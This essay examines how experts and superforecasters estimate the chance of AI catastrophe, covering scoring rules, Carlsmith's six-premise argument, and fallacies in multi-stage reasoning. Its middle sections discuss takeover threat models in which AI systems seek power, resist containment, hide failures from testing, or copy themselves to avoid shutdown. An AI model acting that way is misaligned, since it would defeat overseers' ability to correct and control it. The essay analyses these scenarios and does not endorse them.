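# Forecasting AI catastrophe under deep uncertainty, and judging who forecasts it well

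## What is being forecast and how a forecast is scored

Researchers, professional forecasters and the staff of AI companies disagree widely about the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe this century. The Forecasting Research Institute measured this disagreement in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a person selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. Other people's estimates differ much more. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists one outside estimate of 0.0005%, while Scott Alexander,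 who reviewed the tournament in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, had earlier estimated 33%.

### The outcome and the date

Some of that spread comes from people forecasting different things. The XPT's organisers counted human extinction as having happened if AI cut the world's population below 5,000. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens to them. The XPT's organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of all people within five years. Perhaps nothing in recorded history would meet even that threshold. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, by Astral Codex Ten's figures, but over decades.

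A probability for one of these outcomes can't be used as a probability for another. A war with AI-designed weapons that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. A permanent loss of control in which nobody died would be existential but would not count as a catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of 10% for AI isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38%, because Ord was estimating existential catastrophe by 2120 and they were estimating extinction by 2100. The superforecasters gave 2.13% for catastrophe by 2100, more than five times their figure for extinction, and the AI experts gave 12% for catastrophe.

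The end date of a forecast matters as much. In Hadshar's tables, the median superforecaster puts the chance of extinction at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, so the same group can seem almost unconcerned or moderately worried depending on which year a journalist quotes.

Public debate mostly ignores all this and speaks of "p(doom)", a person's probability of some kind of AI disaster. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several such figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that works on making AI systems do what people intend, puts human extinction within the next decade above 10%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has given 10% to 20% for extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly". Amodei's figure has no defined outcome, so it can't be usefully compared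 with the others. Hubinger's figure has a defined outcome and date, and it conflicts sharply with the 0.03% that superforecasters gave for a longer period. However, the superforecasters stopped updating in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and Hubinger was writing in 2026.

### Probability without a count of past cases

These numbers are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something, given their evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. They can't be calculated from past frequencies, because there are no known cases of AI wiping out the species that built it. Betting is one way to give such a number a meaning. A person who gives an event a 10% probability should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.

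The economist Frank Knight illustrated the idea in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) with an urn of red and black balls. One man knows only that the urn holds both colours. Another knows that it holds three red balls for each black one, so for him the chance of drawing red is 75%. If the first man has to bet, he must treat the colours as equally likely. His 50% is reasonable given what he knows, but it reflects his ignorance more than the urn's contents.

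Degrees of belief still have to obey the rules of probability. A forecaster can't consistently believe that extinction by 2050 is more likely than extinction by 2100, or that extinction is more likely than existential catastrophe, which includes it. Checking for such errors can't show whether 3% or 0.38% is the better forecast, since both can belong to a consistent set of beliefs.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability should rest on either a record of similar cases or a trustworthy model. They do not claim that probabilities for unique events are meaningless. Forecasters of asteroid impacts have both kinds of support. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, and they can use physics to estimate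 how big an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters of AI catastrophe, they argue, have neither, so their probabilities are "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Knight had already drawn roughly this distinction, using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A mathematician can calculate the odds of a fair die without throwing it. An insurer cannot calculate a building's chance of burning down that way, but can tabulate fires among many buildings and charge accordingly. Knight also described champagne makers, who lose a fairly constant share of their bottles to bursting and so treat the loss as an ordinary cost. These are all cases of risk. Human extinction caused by AI resembles none of them, so in Knight's terms it is uncertainty. People can still name a probability for it, as the man at the urn had to, but they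 have much less evidence for their number than an insurer has.

Policy analysts later widened the idea. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research organisation RAND, speak of deep uncertainty when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of the following:

- the right model of how the main forces behind the future interact
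- the probabilities to put on the uncertain quantities in that model
- how to value the possible outcomes

Lempert and colleagues add disagreement to Knight's distinction, which concerns what can be measured. In their sense, a question can be deeply uncertain because several confident people hold incompatible views and nothing available will settle the matter. Lempert and colleagues had problems such as climate change in mind, but the AI dispute fits every part of their definition. Its participants disagree about how advanced AI would behave, about the probabilities, and about values. On values, some count the loss of all future generations as part of the harm of extinction, and so treat even a tiny chance of it as an emergency.

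### Starting from similar cases

Suppose a driver wants to know the chance of having an accident next year. An insurer starts from the share of drivers in the same city who had one last year. That share is the base rate, and the drivers in the city are the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable. The insurer may then narrow the class to drivers of the same age with the same type of car. Estimating from comparable cases in this way is called taking the outside view. The driver will probably take the inside view, reasoning from details of their own situation such as a careful temperament, good brakes and a quiet road to work.

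The choice of reference class matters much more for AI than for car insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a car insurer's estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which past data it uses, which an insurer can tolerate. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects the comparisons people have proposed for AI, including corporations and the effects of human intelligence. Depending on how one combines and interprets them, the starting probability that AI more capable than humans causes extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

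### Calibration and scoring rules

When outcomes become known, forecasters have good ways to check one another. The simplest is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a weather forecaster says "20% chance of rain" on a hundred days, it should rain on about twenty of them. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast cannot be well or badly calibrated. Calibration alone also doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

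Scoring rules deal with this by grading each forecast once the outcome is known, with credit for being confident as well as for being right. Let p be the forecast probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two common rules are:

- Brier score = (p − o)². Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.
- Logarithmic score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not. Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better.

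If a forecaster gives an event a 10% probability and it does not happen, the Brier score is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 and the logarithmic score is ln 0.9, or about −0.105. If the event happens, the Brier score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the logarithmic score is ln 0.1, or about −2.303. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q but reports p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope as p changes is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p equals q, so any other report makes the expected score worse. The logarithmic rule penalizes extreme mistakes more heavily. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, which later successes can dilute, but a logarithmic score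 of minus infinity, which keeps their average at minus infinity however well they forecast afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this lopsided penalty inflates estimates of AI risk, because a forecaster with only a vague range in mind will play safe and report its upper end. The formula doesn't fully support this, since an unsure forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of the range, as their own footnote says. But the mean can still mislead. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01% should report about 5%, a number that neither view supports. That is the right figure for weighing costs and benefits, but a listener who takes it as a measurement of the danger will misread what the forecaster believes.

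### Why AI extinction resists scoring

The table gives the scores that the XPT's two medians would earn, with 10% and 0% for comparison.

| Forecast of extinction by 2100 | Brier, no extinction | Brier, extinction | Log, no extinction | Log, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.941 | −0.030 | −3.507 |
| 0.38% | 0.00001 | 0.992 | −0.004 | −5.573 |
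| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

If humanity is still here in 2100, the superforecasters will have the better score, but by a margin too small to be meaningful. They put the chance of survival at 99.62% and the experts put it at 97%, so an observer who began with even odds on which group was right should end at about 50.7% for the superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten also argues that surviving once would provide hardly any evidence either way. Unlike daily weather forecasts, these forecasts can't be tested on repeated outcomes.

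The lack of precedent also means that no forecaster has a track record on events of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if someone with a superb record on elections announced, without giving reasons, that aliens would land within a year, the record would persuade nobody, because calling elections is too unlike predicting alien landings. People disagree about how much AI extinction differs from the questions on which superforecasters earned their reputation, which is a matter of judgement.

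Most of the people who made forecasts for 2100 will not live to see that year. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it plans to compare the participants' accuracy on questions that come due in 2024, 2030 and 2050. This comparison may show whether people who do well early also do well later. Early accuracy may not carry over, since Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that a forecaster can be well calibrated on short, sharply worded questions about AI and poorly calibrated on long, vague ones.

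Finally, extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, so scoring rules would no longer reward honest forecasts of it. If a score is recorded only when humanity survives, the expected Brier score loses its extinction term and becomes (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = 0 whatever the forecaster believes. A forecaster who cared only about points or prize money should therefore answer 0% even if they expected extinction. The XPT's organisers knew of this problem and, on long-run questions, rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts instead, which has its own difficulties.

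People who accept all of this still disagree about what to rely on. Some base their probability on how strong they find the arguments about how advanced AI systems will behave. Others start from how often comparable predictions and comparable dangers came true, and adjust only a little for the particulars of AI. A third group gives more weight to forecasters who have been right about many other questions. Still others, including Narayanan and Kapoor, don't trust any probability here and want governments to choose policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates.

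## The case for trusting arguments about how AI will behave

People who give high estimates usually reach them by reasoning about what sort of AI systems companies will build, what those systems will try to do, and whether anyone could stop them. The absence of past AI catastrophes doesn't reassure them much, because no AI system has yet been able to take control from people. Similarly, villagers below a new dam can't judge its safety from the centuries when the valley had no dam, so they need an engineer who understands concrete and water pressure.

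Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, make an especially confident version of the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train an AI system by reinforcing behaviour they like, which doesn't let them choose the aims it ends up with. In their view, a system far more capable than people would find new ways to pursue those aims, and for almost any aim, people would be in the way or using resources the system could use. They call disaster "horribly straightforward", though they spend little time on when such systems will arrive, as Lawfare notes in its review.

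A forecaster can consistently be sure of the outcome but unsure of the date and the method. An amateur playing chess against the program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this kind of contrast under the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls" in *Resources for Introduction*, part of the book's online supplement. But the chess prediction is easy because Stockfish plays to win and people have watched it win many games. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether advanced AI will work against people at all.

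The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes a more cautious and more detailed argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He argues that because power is useful for almost any goal, a system that makes plans and understands how power would affect them has a reason to gain and keep it, even if its designers never intended this. Such a system would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike the contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. If he is right, the safety record of other technologies is a poor guide to AI, because none of them actively resisted people's efforts to control it.

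### The second-species analogy

Proponents who distrust precedent still rely on the precedent of humans controlling the fate of chimpanzees, seemingly because of their intelligence more than their strength. They argue that people should therefore be wary of building anything more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith lists Toby Ord among several writers who argue this way. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith describes AI developers as learning to build "something akin to a second advanced species", one that people may not be able to control.

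The analogy is good evidence that one kind of creature can gain lasting control over another, without malice, by planning, learning and cooperating better. It is much weaker evidence about how likely AI is to gain such control over humans. As Carlsmith points out, chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A single uneducated human might also fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so accumulated culture and technology may explain human dominance as well as individual intelligence does. People also choose how to train AI systems and can test them before release, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Carlsmith doesn't find this last difference wholly comforting, because evolution is itself a selection process that produced minds with aims of their own.

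*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* describes species that threaten each other and cooperate anyway. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander close to their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. But the wolves and the monkeys are fairly evenly matched and each has something to offer, whereas a much more capable AI system might need nothing from people.

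The analogy also fits several outcomes, since humans have wiped out some species, ignored others and bred chickens by the billion. At most, it supports worry about losing control, not about extinction in particular.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's main contribution was to split the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and estimate the probability of each. Each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six estimates gives the probability that all the premises are true.

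| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
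| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two premises at 40% lower the total most. On the difficulty of building safe systems, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to make a system with no tendency at all to seek unintended power, but he thinks developers might manage to make one that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet. Training heavily against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should catch many failures unless the system is hiding them. On disempowerment, he notes that $1 trillion of damage equals about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than all of humanity losing control. An incident that large might provoke product recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans. But he doubts that governments would coordinate well, and he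 expects the least careful developers to put pressure on the rest.

Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but didn't publish new figures for the premises. In November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he wrote that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's whole future. That figure has no end date, so it isn't simply an update of the 2070 forecast.

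Small changes to the premises' probabilities have a large combined effect. Adding ten percentage points to each, with the last capped at 100%, gives 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1, or 12.7%. Subtracting ten points from each gives 1.6%. Few people could confidently say whether they would give one of these premises 40% or 50%, yet changes of that size produce an eightfold range. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

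Some of the premises look firmer now than they did in 2021. Someone who regards the first two as settled, because companies are already building capable AI agents as fast as they can, would replace 65% and 80% with 100%. If Carlsmith's other numbers stay the same, the total becomes 9.9%. Rapid AI progress can't raise those two premises any further, so anyone who estimates a much higher total has to argue that the systems will be hard to make safe or that people will fail to contain them.

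Carlsmith also wrote a version of his argument with only three premises: powerful AI will arrive, making it safe will be difficult, and unsafe systems will go on to disempower humanity. He gave these 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to just under 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Of this seventeenfold difference, the first premise accounts for a factor of only 1.3, the second for 2.7, and the third for nearly 5.

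Soares is so confident about disempowerment partly because he thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they wasted the warning from COVID-19. Carlsmith answered that much smaller nuclear accidents, at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, had changed policy a great deal.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) now provides a little evidence on this point. It describes a year of alarming but non-catastrophic incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face, and a burst of activity from companies and officials in response. Its writer became more hopeful as a result, but still gave people only a 30% chance of catching and stopping a dangerous system in time. These events count against the prediction that nobody would react, but they don't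 show whether the reaction will be enough, or whether trillion-dollar warnings are as rare as Soares believes.

### The conjunction fallacy

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and P(B given A) is at most 1. People often judge otherwise when the extra event makes a story more coherent, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1983 with professional forecasters. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario was only one way the first could happen.

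People can easily make this error when they read stories about AI catastrophe. Soares describes a system that designs microscopic machines, which spread unnoticed into every human bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. Each detail makes the danger easier to picture but the exact story less likely. In his defence, Soares says he is claiming only that a sufficiently capable system would find some plan that works, not predicting this particular one. That is far more likely than any one example.

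In his reply, Carlsmith tested that defence by taking away the vivid examples and seeing how much confidence remained. Without advanced nanotechnology or biotechnology, he found it harder to tell stories in which an AI system takes over, although he thought methods that nobody has imagined might be the largest category. Soares thought that unlimited hacking or the direct manipulation of human minds would also be enough for a takeover. So the charge has some force against readers whose belief depends on one gripping scenario, but less against those who have considered several and expect others.

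The objection about the conjunction fallacy has least force against Carlsmith's six premises. He multiplies their probabilities, which is the usual remedy for the fallacy, so each condition he adds lowers the total. Carlsmith also warns that shortening an argument can hide how many assumptions it depends on. "AI will be built and will take over" has only two parts, but it still assumes that the systems make plans, that developers fail to make them safe and that nobody stops them.

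### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that people who try to avoid the conjunction fallacy often make the opposite mistake. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination for president, and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. When Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two. Prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, implied a 74% chance.

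Yudkowsky blames such errors on three habits. People don't revise their view of the later stages enough when they imagine the earlier ones succeeding. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also avoid very high or very low probabilities, so adding stages lowers the product of the probabilities whatever the subject.

A simple model of Silver's case shows how much the first habit can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he is weak, with a 40% chance of passing each. His chance of passing the first stage is 50%, as Silver assumed, but his chance of passing all six is 11%, seven times what Silver's multiplication gives. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably strong, so his chance of passing the last two is 72%, very close to the market's figure. The model is consistent with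 a point in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance at the start. His mistake was to give too low a chance of passing the remaining stages to a candidate who had already passed four.

Carlsmith knew of this problem and tried to choose each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises were true. In his exchange with Soares, he conceded that he might not have adjusted them enough. He was considering a higher figure for disempowerment, because the worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may largely be the worlds in which it disempowers everyone. Raising that figure from 40% to 80% would double his total to about 10%. But Carlsmith saw less reason to link the other premises. How hard it is to make AI safe has no obvious connection with how soon powerful AI arrives, so assuming that it arrives by 2070 shouldn't change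 his view of the difficulty much.

Estimates also differ because some overlook routes to catastrophe, though this is partly because people define the outcome differently. Carlsmith left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI, and he called his figure a lower bound even for power-seeking AI. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, assumes that AGI, meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks, arrives by 2070. It then estimates about a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI, and about 12% from all AGI-related causes. However, Carlsmith doubts that he missed many routes to catastrophe from power-seeking AI, since almost any story of an AI takeover includes most of his premises.

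The charge about middling probabilities is harder to settle. If people give each stage about 50%, six stages produce 1.6% and three produce 12.5%, regardless of the facts. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two and suspected that the number of stages had largely determined the answer. Carlsmith's three-premise version gave almost the same total as his longer one, but this is weak evidence against the suspicion, because he had already settled on 5% and deliberately kept his versions consistent. Soares's own estimates are stronger evidence. Splitting the argument from three premises into six lowered his total modestly, from 77% to 69%, even though he knew about the fallacy and was trying to avoid it.

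A long chain of conditions doesn't have to produce a small probability. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* multiplies the probabilities of eleven conditions for doom and gets 42%, an average of about 92% per step, before adjusting the result for other people's opinions. People who find every step very likely can also get a high result. The method is more likely to mislead people who think modesty requires them never to go above 80%, since eleven steps at 80% come to less than 9%.

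Calling the method a fallacy therefore goes too far. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* accepts that Silver got Trump wrong but notes that the same reasoning would have been right about Herman Cain, another outsider who briefly led the polls. A comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used stages all the time. The example Yudkowsky called the worst was blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman agreed that people can misuse the method. Several commenters complained that Yudkowsky had not shown which of Kaufman's numbers were wrong.

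titotal notes a less discussed weakness of long chains, which is that errors compound when people multiply uncertain numbers. If each of six estimates is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the errors are unrelated, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. If all six are wrong by that much in the same direction, the product will be wrong by a factor of about 11. Multiplication makes the answer less reliable in both directions, so it isn't in itself a reason to expect the true risk to be higher than the product.

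### Many routes to disaster, or many conditions for survival

Yudkowsky and Soares think arguments about AI catastrophe are usually presented backwards. Carlsmith lists things that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur, which makes survival the default. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather list the many ways things could go wrong, or the many things that must go right.

An argument is disjunctive when any one of several conditions is enough to establish its conclusion. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses one to argue that AI systems able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform people. Greater speed might be enough by itself, and so might greater mathematical ability. This is a good reason to be confident that AI will surpass humans in important ways. But all these advantages support the same step of the argument, and they don't make AI any more likely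 to have harmful goals.

Listing dangers can inflate an estimate, just as listing stages can shrink one. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the risk of slightly overestimating each of many routes and then adding them up. If someone gives each of ten routes to disaster a 10% chance, the sum is 100%, which is correct only if no two of them could happen together. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is 65%. If all ten depend on the same underlying failure, it could be as low as 10%. People seldom write such sums down and tend to say only that the case for disaster is disjunctive, so nobody can check how much the routes overlap.

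Soares also lists things that must go right for humanity to survive, which might be at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Someone who wanted to seem reasonably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares made up these figures to show that the same modest-sounding numbers can produce a high or a low estimate of doom, depending on whether doom or survival requires every condition to be met. Carlsmith had tried to guard against framing effects by restating his argument in terms of survival, which he put at about 95%. Soares pointed out that this wasn't an independent check, because survival still needed only one premise of the same argument to fail.

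Carlsmith replied that nobody has shown that survival requires all three conditions. People might have less than 20 years and still succeed, or solve an easy problem with a mediocre research community. Multiplying the three numbers leaves out these possibilities, each of which adds to the chance of survival. Yudkowsky's warning about overlooked routes therefore also applies to Soares's list. His warning about later stages applies too, because if humanity were competent enough to meet one condition, it would be more likely to meet the others.

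Which framing is right depends on the claim. Carlsmith thinks some claims do consist of many separate conditions, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Others have one underlying cause. If Trump's chances mostly depended on whether he was an effective campaigner, a forecaster should have estimated that directly. For AI, the choice depends on what it takes to keep or lose control of highly capable systems once people have built them. Soares believes that keeping control takes a series of difficult successes, while Carlsmith leans towards the view that losing it takes a series of failures. Each chose a list that fits what he already believed, so the form of the list isn't evidence for either view.

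### Whether long arguments about the future usually fail

Some people accept every correction above and still won't rely on the answer. Carlsmith partly shares their doubt. He writes that his whole picture feels like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often for reasons nobody discussed at the time. More work on the six premises can't remove this worry, because it concerns whatever the premises leave out.

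Carlsmith defends such arguments by noting that some forecasts about the distant future are sound, such as that the climate will be hotter. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* objects to grouping AI warnings with failed prophecies of the end of the world, most of which came from cranks or religious zealots. It instead compares them with cases in which leading experts warned that their own field might cause human extinction, and the only one it identifies besides AI is nuclear weapons. That comparison removes much of the reason to dismiss the warnings, but one other case can't provide a useful estimate of how often such warnings come true.

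Things that nobody has thought of could also make matters worse. A forecaster who expects surprises should be less confident in any specific story, including the one in which companies notice each problem in time and fix it. Surprises are a reason to expect safety only if catastrophe occurs in just a narrow range of possible futures, which Soares denies.

Carlsmith had already tried to allow for this doubt, if only "hazily", when he chose his probabilities, so reducing his 5% again could count it twice. How much to reduce the figure depends on how often similar predictions have failed, which nobody can learn from an argument about how AI will behave.

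## The case for trusting precedent and base rates

People who give low estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe usually start with the historical record. Prophets and scientists have predicted the end of the world many times, and it hasn't come. Societies have mostly taken decades to change, even when adopting inventions as important as electricity. Someone who starts from these facts needs strong evidence to reach even 2% or 3%.

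In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of discussion. By the end, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a near-permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100, while the median worried participant gave 20%. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the example of large mammals dying out on most continents after humans arrived.

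The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of thinking. But their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. One reader who commented on the results thought the worried group had more to explain. A sceptic can point out that nobody has ever built a machine with human-level general intelligence, or a supply chain that could keep going without people, while someone predicting a catastrophe has to explain why that is about to change.

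The XPT's teams had written down their reasons a year earlier, and Hadshar quotes many of them. A common argument against extinction was that killing everyone would be difficult. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, both well above the tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors. Another thought that an AI system at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons. These are good reasons to doubt extinction, but weaker reasons to doubt a permanent loss of control, since scattered survivors might have no say in what happened next.

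The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, almost 90 times their figure for natural causes (0.0043%), so they weren't simply copying a base rate. Doubts about whether AGI would arrive explain only part of their low figure. Among those who answered a later survey, the median forecast was 0.225%, and it rose to just 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070.

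### Base-rate neglect

Sceptics often accuse worried forecasters of base-rate neglect, which means judging a case by its particulars while giving too little weight to how often such things happen. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 feared dangers turns out to be real, so the odds that a given danger is real start at 1 to 999. A forecaster then finds evidence that is 20 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Multiplying the starting odds by this 20, called the likelihood ratio, gives odds of 20 to 999, or a probability of about 2%. A forecaster who ignores the base rate of 1 in 1,000 takes the odds to be 20 to 1 and concludes that the danger is about 95% likely to be real.

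If 100 out of 100,000 feared dangers are real, the other 99,900 are false alarms. Evidence that turns up for 80% of the real dangers and 4% of the false alarms will turn up for 80 real dangers and 3,996 false alarms. Only about 2% of the feared dangers with this evidence are real.

Even experts neglect base rates. In 1978 the physician Ward Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease, if the disease affects 1 in 1,000 people and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The answer is about 2% if the test catches every real case, but almost half of the group said 95%.

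Worried forecasters can reply that 1 in 1,000 is the wrong place to start, or that their evidence is much stronger than 20 to 1. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 20% takes a likelihood ratio of about 250. Even if evidence that strong appears for every real danger, it can appear for no more than 1 in 250 of the dangers that are not real. A theoretical argument that convinces intelligent people probably doesn't meet this condition, because intelligent people have been convinced of many dangers that came to nothing. An AI system that copied itself and avoided being shut down during a test might come closer. This fits the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that sceptics were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments but expected to change their minds if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities.

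People can also overestimate rare events while trying to be modest. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance of an enormous eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks 1% would be overconfident, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. Knowing little about a danger is a reason to look for a base rate, and a geologist could have given Ed one.

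### Extraordinary claims about AI progress

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad applies similar reasoning to the idea that AI systems will improve themselves until they are vastly more intelligent than people. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the speed and length of the growth that would follow. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad calls such claims extraordinary, meaning that they have a low prior probability and need correspondingly strong evidence.

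Fast growth often slows down. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to the growth of the world's population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The world entered 2026 with a little over 8 billion people. Thorstad cites a United Nations forecast that the population will level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect AI progress to slow too. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process can be made instant but the last tenth can't be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Building chip factories and power stations takes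 time, however clever the designer is. Thorstad also cites research on chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

These objections are strong against growth without limit, but weaker against growth that is merely too fast for people to handle. By Thorstad's own figures, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept improving exponentially because companies spent so much more on it. AI systems that could do research would be another way to add effort quickly. A tenfold speed-up, though limited, would fit a decade of progress into a year. The evidence from chess also depends on the scale used. Every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

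A catastrophe might not require explosive growth. Thorstad acknowledges that Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on it, but says Carlsmith has more to prove without it. Slower progress would give people time to react and rival AI projects time to catch up. Less powerful systems would also have more trouble destroying humanity. Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon probably wouldn't do that. He thinks Carlsmith says too little about how AI systems would use hacking, money and influence to defeat everyone permanently.

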